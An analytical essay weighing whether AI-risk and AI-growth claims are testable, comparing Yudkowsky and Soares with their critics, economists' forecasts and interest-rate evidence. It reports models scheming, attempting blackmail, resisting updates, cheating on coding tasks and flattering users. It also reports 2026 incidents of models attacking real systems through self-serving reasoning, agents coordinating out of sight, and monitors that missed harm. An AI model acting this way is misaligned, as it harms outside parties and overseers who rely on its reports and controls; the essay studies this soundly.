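A chess player's goal is known, but Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". The chess analogy therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but not the claim that nearly anything it might want would mean our deaths. In chess one player's win is the other's loss, whereas an AI might get most of what it wanted and leave people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that slightly human-like preferences mostly wouldn't give us even a slightly nice future. They think an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty could still produce a bad future. They may be right, but this part of the case rests on reasoning about values, and no record of past games supports it.

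Predictable endpoints also tend to come with signs along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear next month, and a grandmaster can usually see that Stockfish is ahead long before checkmate. Sometimes an endpoint can be foreseen without such signs. Leonardo da Vinci was right that people could fly, because birds did, though he couldn't have said what kind of machine would do it first. But birds showed only that flight was possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim far more than that extinction is possible, so it is fair to ask them what signs to expect before it happens.

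### Alien drives or human ones

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make that demand in their November 2025 critique. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They have a financial stake in the answer, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a book to sell, and this is a reason to check the argument carefully.

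Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, and call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from weaker systems. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six cases:

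- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail.
- Nine of ten models in a staged scenario chose to let a person die rather than be updated.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became a flatterer after an update.
- Several chatbots fed their users' delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

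Barnett and colleagues answer that all six examples are distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. If a model with human drives is about as likely to do these things as a model with alien ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the list is little evidence for either view. The same page of the supplement describes stranger cases, in which chatbots left to talk to each other drift into gibberish and a Claude model kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These cases fit alien drives much better, but they are much less frightening.

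It may not matter much whether an AI's drives are human-like or alien. One reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that even a single superintelligent human would be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that alien drives don't guarantee doom either, though they would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals of its own as hard as it could. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. If he is right, researchers learn more by measuring how safely a model follows instructions than by arguing over how human it is.

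### How much is good behavior worth?

Barnett and colleagues also think Yudkowsky and Soares give good behavior too little weight. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that companies trained the models to seem friendly, so friendly behavior reveals little about what drives them. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning implies a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be a poisoner, since most of the possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous.

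We dismiss the theory that a colleague's cookies are poisoned because long experience shows that hardly any colleagues are poisoners. We have no comparable experience of superintelligence, and the colleague, unlike an AI, wasn't trained for months to look generous. But the comparison does expose a weakness in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that most of the goals that could lead an AI to play a friendly role would turn out badly if it pursued them hard. Counting possible goals gives a probability only if training picks among them more or less at random, and that is what's in dispute.

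Yudkowsky and Soares would look at edge cases, meaning strange or high-pressure situations, to tell a friendly AI from one with odd drives that usually coincide with friendliness. Some hypothetical numbers show why that is reasonable.

| What people observe | Probability if the AI is friendly | Probability if it has odd drives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behavior in an ordinary chat | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 to 1 |
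| Good behavior in an edge case | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 for friendly |
| Bad behavior in an edge case | 5% | 40% | 8 to 1 for odd drives |

A million pleasant chats don't change the odds here, but ten good results in a row from edge cases favor the hypothesis that the AI is friendly by about 99 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore discount everyday friendliness without making their theory unfalsifiable, as long as they count good behavior in edge cases against it. Their page lists failures but gives no success rate that would change their minds. Good results are also weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested, because an AI with odd drives might then behave well on purpose.

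### The first attempt that counts

The book's central reply to evidence from today's models is that engineers must learn everything "before" and apply it "after". "Before" is when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after" is when it would succeed if it tried. According to *A Closer Look at Before and After*, anyone who applies lessons from the weaker AI to the stronger one is relying on an untested theory of how minds change between the two stages.

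On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone defending AI risk arguments against the critique added that some of them are logical rather than empirical, since the relevant behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. When researchers produce that behavior in a weaker system, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial. If only the catastrophe itself would be convincing evidence, no true warning could meet a demand for direct evidence in time.

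Only the final step of the argument for catastrophe can be excused from testing on the grounds that the evidence would come too late. Anyone predicting a disaster could make the same excuse. Arvind Narayanan compares such arguments to a warning that aliens might land tomorrow, so we should take costly measures today. The premises about training concern systems that already exist. Researchers could study one generation of models, record how they expect the next to behave in unfamiliar edge cases, and check their predictions against the results. If the predictions held up across large jumps in ability, the theory of how minds change would no longer be untested. If they repeatedly failed, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares years before anyone built a superintelligence.

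Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp "before" and "after". They expect that AIs will for a time be like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that people can notice and fix problems during that time. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the reply that gradual progress still leads to a point beyond which "failure kills the observer".

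Both sides have a point. Gradual progress greatly reduces the risk, but only if people can see failures and repair them. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose AI reaches the dangerous level in ten steps, and at each step there is a 10% chance that the existing safety methods stop working. If people see and repair every failure at the first nine steps, only a failure at the tenth can kill them, and the risk is 10%. If failures stay hidden until the AI is strong enough to win, a failure at any step can kill them, and the risk is 65% (1 − 0.9 to the tenth power).

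They might well show. The discussion of the same review raises the case of an AI that has only a 10% chance of taking over but might try anyway because it expects more powerful AIs to come later. A failed attempt like this would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. Years without one should count only slightly against their view, because a more patient AI would wait.

The review criticizes the book for dwelling on accidents with reactors and spacecraft and never mentioning the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. That selection makes sense only if one failure would end everything, which is what the book needs to prove.

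### Could anything refute the optimists?

Barnett and colleagues believe that people will make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing it, watching what goes wrong and correcting it. Their best evidence is that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also commit to two expectations: that there will be a middle period in which people can correct mistakes, and that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

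But they don't name a failure that would prove them wrong. Every accident that people survive and patch can be counted as another success of the method, so only an accident that nobody survives could count against it. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for the same fault. They could fix it by committing to a rate at which models will take seriously harmful actions in unfamiliar edge cases. If that rate kept rising with each generation despite the patches, it would count against their claim. So would a severe failure with no milder precursor.

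Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who oppose basing policy on extinction probabilities, also argue that people will have many chances to shape AI's effects. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain from new abilities to useful products to changes in how people and organisations work, in which the later steps are slow. In his slides, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

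The newsletter describes the thesis as "almost tautological" to people who share this picture, and as a prescription as much as a prediction. It adds that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's view of the thesis. Taken alone, these remarks would make the thesis very hard to refute. If things went badly, its supporters could say that people hadn't followed the prescription. The remark about breakthroughs is easier to defend, because the thesis is about how fast abilities spread through the economy, so the evidence has to come from the economy.

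Elsewhere, though, Narayanan and Kapoor have been unusually willing to say what would count against their view. Narayanan named several such observations in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra. Another comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk article that he and Kapoor wrote with their main opponents. Those opponents had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

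| Observation | What they have said about it | Weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|
| By 2026, a general assistant books flights and sends emails well enough that Narayanan wants to use it | It would be "a big shift" | He is the judge |
| Attackers gain on defenders as AI improves | It would suggest a level of ability at which to consider the brakes | It needs regular contests between automated attackers and defenders |
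| AI companies let AI make broad decisions, including about money | It would substantially change Narayanan's views | Companies would have to open their records |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections and similar events | They predict that it won't | None, if both sides answer the same questions |
| Someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade | Their view would have failed or stopped being useful | They doubt that people will recognise AGI |

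*Common Ground* defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The newsletter warns that we won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterward. A condition for failure is of little use if nobody can tell when it has been met, so the authors should choose a measure now. They also think their framework might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI, so they could still defend it if strong AGI arrived that way.

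The break-ins into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network are slightly relevant to the second row, but they are weaker evidence than the contests Narayanan asked for because the network had no active defenders.

The opponents have also made a prediction that could prove wrong. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. If no such loop has begun by the late 2030s, that forecast will have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs.

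Until then, the two camps expect much the same things. Both think the world of early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science on its own, so if this forecast fails, it will count equally against both. Whether it fails may depend on what "on its own" means, because by July 2026 a model working with one researcher had already found the attack on HAWK.

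### The break-ins of 2026

Both sides then had new incidents to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real company's database.

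Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and then considered them closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. Although this explanation came after the event, it could still be tested. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, it should have stopped when it had better evidence that they were real.

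To check, researchers restarted the model partway through the run and edited the evidence it was given. With clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic revised its explanation and blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

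Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently to the same kind of experiment. It had recognised its target as a real company but assumed the exercise allowed attacking it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a mistake about permission explains much of its earlier behaviour.

None of this shows who saw the incidents coming. For that we need what each side had written beforehand.

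| Written beforehand | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: AIs depart from their makers' intentions in strange, high-pressure situations | Anthropic had never tested a situation like this one | Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the task |
| Barnett and colleagues, November 2025: the likeliest risks have precedents, and people can correct them | Anthropic had reported milder forms, and newer models do better | Mythos 5 behaved worse than the older Opus 4.7 |
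| Narayanan, April 2025: assume that every model can escape, and expect early warning | The damage was limited, and proper isolation would have prevented it | Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning |
| *Common Ground*, November 2025: AIs will stay misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss | The evaluations missed it | Nothing |

Both camps signed the forecast that has succeeded most clearly, so it can't favor either of them. It does count against the view that companies had already made their models reliably safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory gave a 90% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, Barnett and colleagues' gave 70%, and the view that AI is easy to make nice gave 10%. The incident would move someone evenly split between the first two only from 50% to 56% in favor of Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would move someone evenly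 split between the first and the last from 50% to 90%. People who choose these numbers after the event can get nearly any answer they like, so they should have published them earlier.

The incidents also show how two people can read the same record and disagree about whether a behavior is rare. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six transcripts, or about 1 transcript in 23,500. But when researchers recreated the worst situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Barnett and colleagues are thinking of the overall rate when they call bad behavior rare, while Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of the rate in a particular situation when they ask about edge cases. The second figure matters more for an AI that will one day work in conditions nobody has tried.

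Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Anthropic's checks mostly support the claim that control is possible. Its live blocking monitors catch this behavior reliably, and safeguards from a released model would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The claim that control isn't particularly hard looks weaker. A company with every reason to isolate its tests failed to do so, and one set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the harm wasn't real. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports a case that the configuration mistake can't explain, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

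In July, during a test with their safety refusals turned down, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. More than a year earlier, Cotra had told Narayanan she worried that misaligned AIs might coordinate to undermine human control. These agents did coordinate, but they seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the test, not to gain control.

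SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged readers to keep the OpenAI incident in proportion, because the company had deliberately lowered the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. This is correct, but it would have been more persuasive as a forecast. Anyone who thinks safeguards make the difference can predict now how often the next models will break out with and without them.

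Anthropic has since added a test like the one Mythos 5 failed, and its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the severely harmful action in about 30% of runs. Barnett and colleagues would expect a fall from 80% to 30%, but it would also happen if developers had fixed only the fault they knew about, as Yudkowsky and Soares would suspect. The models also acted only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. Results on unfamiliar tests distinguish the two views better. On a new test of biased reasoning that Anthropic had kept out of training, the same two models had the lowest rates of any it has released, which is modest evidence for the optimists' view. Worse results from the next generation on tests its developers have never seen would be evidence for the pessimists' view.

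## Can claims of enormous economic and scientific gains be tested?

In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. Karger and colleagues report this estimate in their survey of economists. Growth is usually called explosive when world output rises by at least 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate and fast enough to double output in less than three years.

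### How growth could run away

Today machines need people to run them. In a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, and a richer society can't buy more workers the way it buys more machines. If AI could do every job, output would double whenever the machines did, and growth would follow a simple rule:

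growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines

Suppose people reinvest a quarter of what they produce, and each dollar of machines yields 40 cents of output a year. The economy then grows by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 20%, and another doubling takes it to 40%.

AI that did research would add a second loop, because output could pay for more artificial scientists, whose ideas would raise output again. Suppose growth starts at 2% and its rate doubles whenever output does. The first four doublings take about 35, 17, 9 and 4 years, and infinitely many would fit into 70 years. Nobody expects infinite output, so the dispute is over what becomes scarce and when. METR's estimate that model improvement at Anthropic has sped up is evidence about only part of this loop, since AI research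 doesn't need the patients, crops or telescopes that other sciences do.

The main objection is that cheap intelligence leaves other bottlenecks in place. Nordhaus (2017) points out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that people can't eat electronic output. Production also needs labor, energy and materials. Suppose AI learns to do half of all work at no cost, but people need the output of both halves in fixed proportions. Moving every worker to the other half doubles output once. If that takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to yearly growth over the period, after which growth returns to its earlier rate.

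Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, found some support for the objection in American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly shrinking share of spending, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. People who believe in explosive growth can also reply that earlier inventions still left a person doing the job. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none means that the number of pilots no longer limits output.

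The two sides therefore expect different things well before growth reaches 30%. If AI can replace people throughout the economy, the owners of machines should collect a rising share of income. If bottlenecks limit growth, AI's work should become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their money on it, while jobs that still need people, such as nursing, absorb more of the workforce.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes widely differing predictions. Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Daron Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI would add 0.12 percentage points to growth. Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to keep growing by 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies within seconds. Growth figures could contradict Aschenbrenner's or Acemoglu's prediction within a few years, but they can hardly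 test Yudkowsky's, which allows fairly ordinary growth until everyone dies.

### Six signs of a singularity

Nordhaus calls the point at which growth takes off the "singularity" and, for his tests, defines it as growth above 20% a year. His model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace one input with another when prices change. If the elasticity is above one, improving machines take a growing share of income and growth accelerates, but if it is below one, their share shrinks and they eventually add almost nothing to growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth looks unremarkable for decades, then exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise steeply, although nearly all income goes to capital.

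In the final article, published in 2021, Nordhaus still judged that the singularity was not near. The results below are from the 2017 draft, whose data end between 2012 and 2015. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has newer figures for 12 indicators, some based on his.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
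|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor is above one | Ambiguous, since it is close to one | Left out as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, on course for 80% around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No, the ratio fell slowly | Left out, because the ratio might fall instead |
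| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but with over a century to go | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity gains | No | Left out for lack of regular data |

The capital-output ratio, in the fourth row, is hard to use as a test because predictions about it conflict. Nordhaus expects capital to grow faster than output as the singularity approaches, which would raise the ratio, while the Stanford researchers think each unit of capital would eventually produce more, which would lower it. Until someone specifies when the ratio should rise and when it should fall, believers could count either change as support.

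The projected dates also deserve little weight. Nordhaus extended the capital share's past rise in a straight line, at just under half a percentage point a year, but the theory he was testing predicts that the rise will accelerate, so his dates would be too late if the theory were true. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* said that Nordhaus also relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change.

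The Stanford researchers compare each indicator with the range they would expect from its behavior up to 2019. They count a value in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. In July 2026, two of the twelve indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Chance would put two or three indicators in the top 20%, so six is more than expected, but many of them move together, which makes a high count by chance more likely. The method also measures each indicator against its 2010 level, so a trend that has simply continued counts as evidence. Both strong indicators continue long upward trends that began before modern chatbots existed.

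Which indicators have moved matters more than how many. Four of the six that have moved concern software, computing equipment or electricity, which companies would also buy in a bubble. The three that measure output and productivity are neutral.

The latest US productivity figures do not settle whether AI is already raising productivity. Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but by only 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Fortune (2026) quotes an economist at Capital Economics who thinks AI is already contributing a lot, because output in information and communications rose while employment there fell. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost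 of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. On that measure, productivity rose by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

Some gains never enter the statistics, because people pay little or nothing for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the value that American consumers get from generative AI, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year, or about 0.6% of US output. If all of that value had appeared in the three years after ChatGPT's launch and official figures had counted none of it, yearly growth would have been about 0.2 percentage points higher than reported, which is too small a gap to conceal explosive growth so far.

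### What interest rates can reveal

Productivity figures can only record a boom that has started. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term interest rates, which depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save, and someone who expects to be dead has none. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more. The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, can be extended to include the risk of death:

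real interest rate = time preference + (elasticity parameter × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Time preference is how much people favor the present for its own sake, and the elasticity parameter describes how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With a time preference of 1%, an elasticity parameter of 1 and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 2% implies a real (after-inflation) interest rate of about 3%, and growth of 30% implies about 31%. With growth back at 2%, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would imply about 8%. High rates would therefore suggest that people expect either very rapid growth or a serious risk of extinction, without showing which.

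Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts covering 89, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth raises long-term real interest rates. They consider share prices a poorer guide because faster growth would raise both profits and the rate at which investors discount them, while extinction would eliminate those profits.

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The formula gives almost exactly this yield for ordinary growth of 2%. But a ten-year yield averages over a decade, and traders may think a boom is possible without being sure of it. Suppose they expect 2% growth for eight years and see some chance that it then jumps to 30% for the last two. Averaging the bond's value over the two scenarios gives these yields.

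| Chance of 30% growth in years nine and ten | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| Certain | 8.6% |

A yield near 3% is strong evidence that the market isn't confident of an explosion within ten years. It is weak evidence against the market seeing a 10% chance, because that would raise the yield by only 0.4 points. If time preference were 0.5% instead of 1%, a 10% chance would fit the actual yield very well. The gap between short and long bonds helps a little, since a boom expected in the 2030s should raise ten-year yields far more than two-year ones. In early December, the ten-year yield was 5.07% and the two-year yield was 4.86%, before adjusting for inflation.

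Using changes in yields avoids some of the guesswork about time preference, and real yields rose in 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the increase in ten-year rates since late February was in real rates, so fear of inflation explains little of it. In July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as mild evidence of a transformation, because they were high but still within their historical range. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models, which attribute the year's rise mostly to higher expected short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Yields alone don't show whether traders expect those rates because they foresee an AI boom, because governments and data-center builders are borrowing heavily, or because the central bank is being strict.

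The most common objection is that bond traders aren't paying attention. Chow and colleagues allowed for this when they first made the argument on a forum, writing that low rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. Anyone who believes the second explanation can borrow long-term at today's fixed rates, which will look low if other investors come to agree. They should also say when they expect that to happen. If they expect it only once transformative AI arrives, interest rates before then can't count against their view.

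Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that a richer person values an extra dollar less. If a dollar in 2036 could buy a cure that no money can buy today, someone who expects to be rich might still want to save.

Unevenly shared gains complicate the test further. The formula depends on the future spending of the people who lend, and a clerk who expects to lose a job to AI has good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing for control of AI labor, which is divided according to their wealth when the technology is invented. In the model, people save to secure a share, but interest rates still rise substantially because lenders want compensation for giving up their chance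 at one. So uneven gains needn't hide the signal in interest rates, though they make it harder to convert a yield into a growth forecast.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues directly asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast US economic growth. Respondents gave one forecast that took everything into account and one for each of three scenarios, in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave that scenario a 14% chance.

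| Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Everything considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if machines outdo people at most things by 2030, the typical economist expects growth like that of the decades after the Second World War. In their written explanations, economists most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In this rapid scenario, they expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57% of the labor force by 2050, which is the pattern the bottleneck argument predicts.

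Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers. The published distributions stop at 10% growth, though some experts gave forecasts well above that, so the charts don't show how likely anyone thinks 30% growth is.

The disagreement was much more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If so, more benchmark records won't settle it. A year of 10% growth would settle it, or come close, because the median economist gives only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will average over 7%, even if AI progress is rapid. Ordinary years are much less informative. For the rest of this decade, economists expect 3.3% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2.5% overall. After five years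 the difference is about 4% of output, which a single recession could erase.

### Three promises from company leaders

The heads of AI companies have made bolder claims, some much easier to test than others. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. This is the most testable of the three claims because it gives a number and a deadline, and official unemployment figures are published every month. The word "could" weakens it, because without a probability no outcome would count against it. It also gives no way to tell whether AI caused the rise, and American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 for other reasons. A better version would predict that unemployment will pass 10% by 2030 while output keeps growing, with the worst losses in the jobs AI does best, a pattern that a recession would be unlikely to produce.

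Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will vanish even as AI creates unprecedented wealth. This prediction is nearly untestable because American output sets a record in most years, so even slow growth produces unprecedented wealth, and new machines have been eliminating classes of jobs since the power loom. Altman could make it testable by naming a rate, such as 5% average growth in output per person from 2027 to 2031.

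Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the largest scientific promise, suggesting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That period begins only when sufficiently powerful AI exists, so if the gains don't appear, a defender can always say that it hasn't begun. Nor can anyone observe what biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI. Progress on named diseases would be much easier to judge. If Amodei said that AI of the necessary power existed by 2027, and that cancer death rates at each age would halve within ten years of that date, statisticians could check both the result and the pace along the way. Slow clinical trials might still make the promise fail, but that is the bottleneck objection again, and it should count against the promise if it proves correct.

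### Spending for fear of missing out

Companies are already spending money based on such promises. In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, CEO of Google and its parent company, told investors that Google's risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than its risk of overinvesting. This is a payoff argument. Suppose a company would waste $100 billion on data centers if AI disappointed. The left column shows how much the company would lose by not building them if AI succeeded.

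| Cost of missing out | Building is worthwhile if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% |
| $500 billion | 17% |
| $5 trillion | 2% |

Like Pascal's mugger, an executive can justify almost any budget by raising the promised payoff. The payoff of building now is usually calculated as if a company that waits is shut out for good, which is doubtful because the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The calculation also leaves out rivals who reason the same way. If five companies each expect 40% of the market, their expectations total 200%, and an investor could check for this today by adding up the companies' plans.

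The argument for building early, that missing out on AI would be worse, has to be tested by comparing companies. If, by 2030, companies that spent little and rented or bought computing power later earn as much from AI, relative to their size, as those that built early, then missing out cost little and the argument was mistaken. AI's success alone wouldn't prove the argument right, because the gains might go to users. The $172 billion in the AI Index, for example, is value that consumers receive without paying for it. Share prices could also fall without disproving the argument, since missing out might have been even worse.

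Returns on the equipment would give an earlier answer. Chips that cost $100 billion and last five years must bring in about $26 billion a year, after running costs, to earn a 10% annual return. If they bring in half of that for two or three years while rental prices for computing power keep falling, the company has overspent. An executive could still reply that the payoff is close and that stopping now would be more dangerous than ever. Boards can guard against this by agreeing in advance, in writing, how much income they expect from each year's data centers and how large a shortfall would lead them to cut the next year's budget.

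## Can people who disagree about AI risk name evidence that would change their minds?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the institute found them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks, the participants debated on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Nearly all of the cruxes had to have an answer by 2030.

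The larger dispute was about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines this as extinction, or a collapse that holds humanity below a million people or $1 trillion of yearly output for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

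Some of that movement came from the news rather than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

The institute's 2022 tournament had ended in much the same way, with neither side materially changing the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Critics suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other's arguments. The 2023 project makes that explanation look weak, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group would have.

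### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues rated each crux by its value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to improve their forecast of catastrophe:

value of information = P(yes) × gain after a yes + P(no) × gain after a no

gain = r × log(r ÷ p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r) ÷ (1 − p))

p is the person's estimate before the answer and r is their estimate after. The gain comes from a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The researchers chose this rule because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

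In their illustration, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of a yes.

| Answer | Probability | New estimate | Gain (base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.054 |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 |

The two new estimates average 25%, as they must. The gains average about 0.013. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. The crux looks stronger when measured in percentage points, because it would move this person's estimate by 7.5 points on average, a fifth of the 37.5 points that the oracle would.

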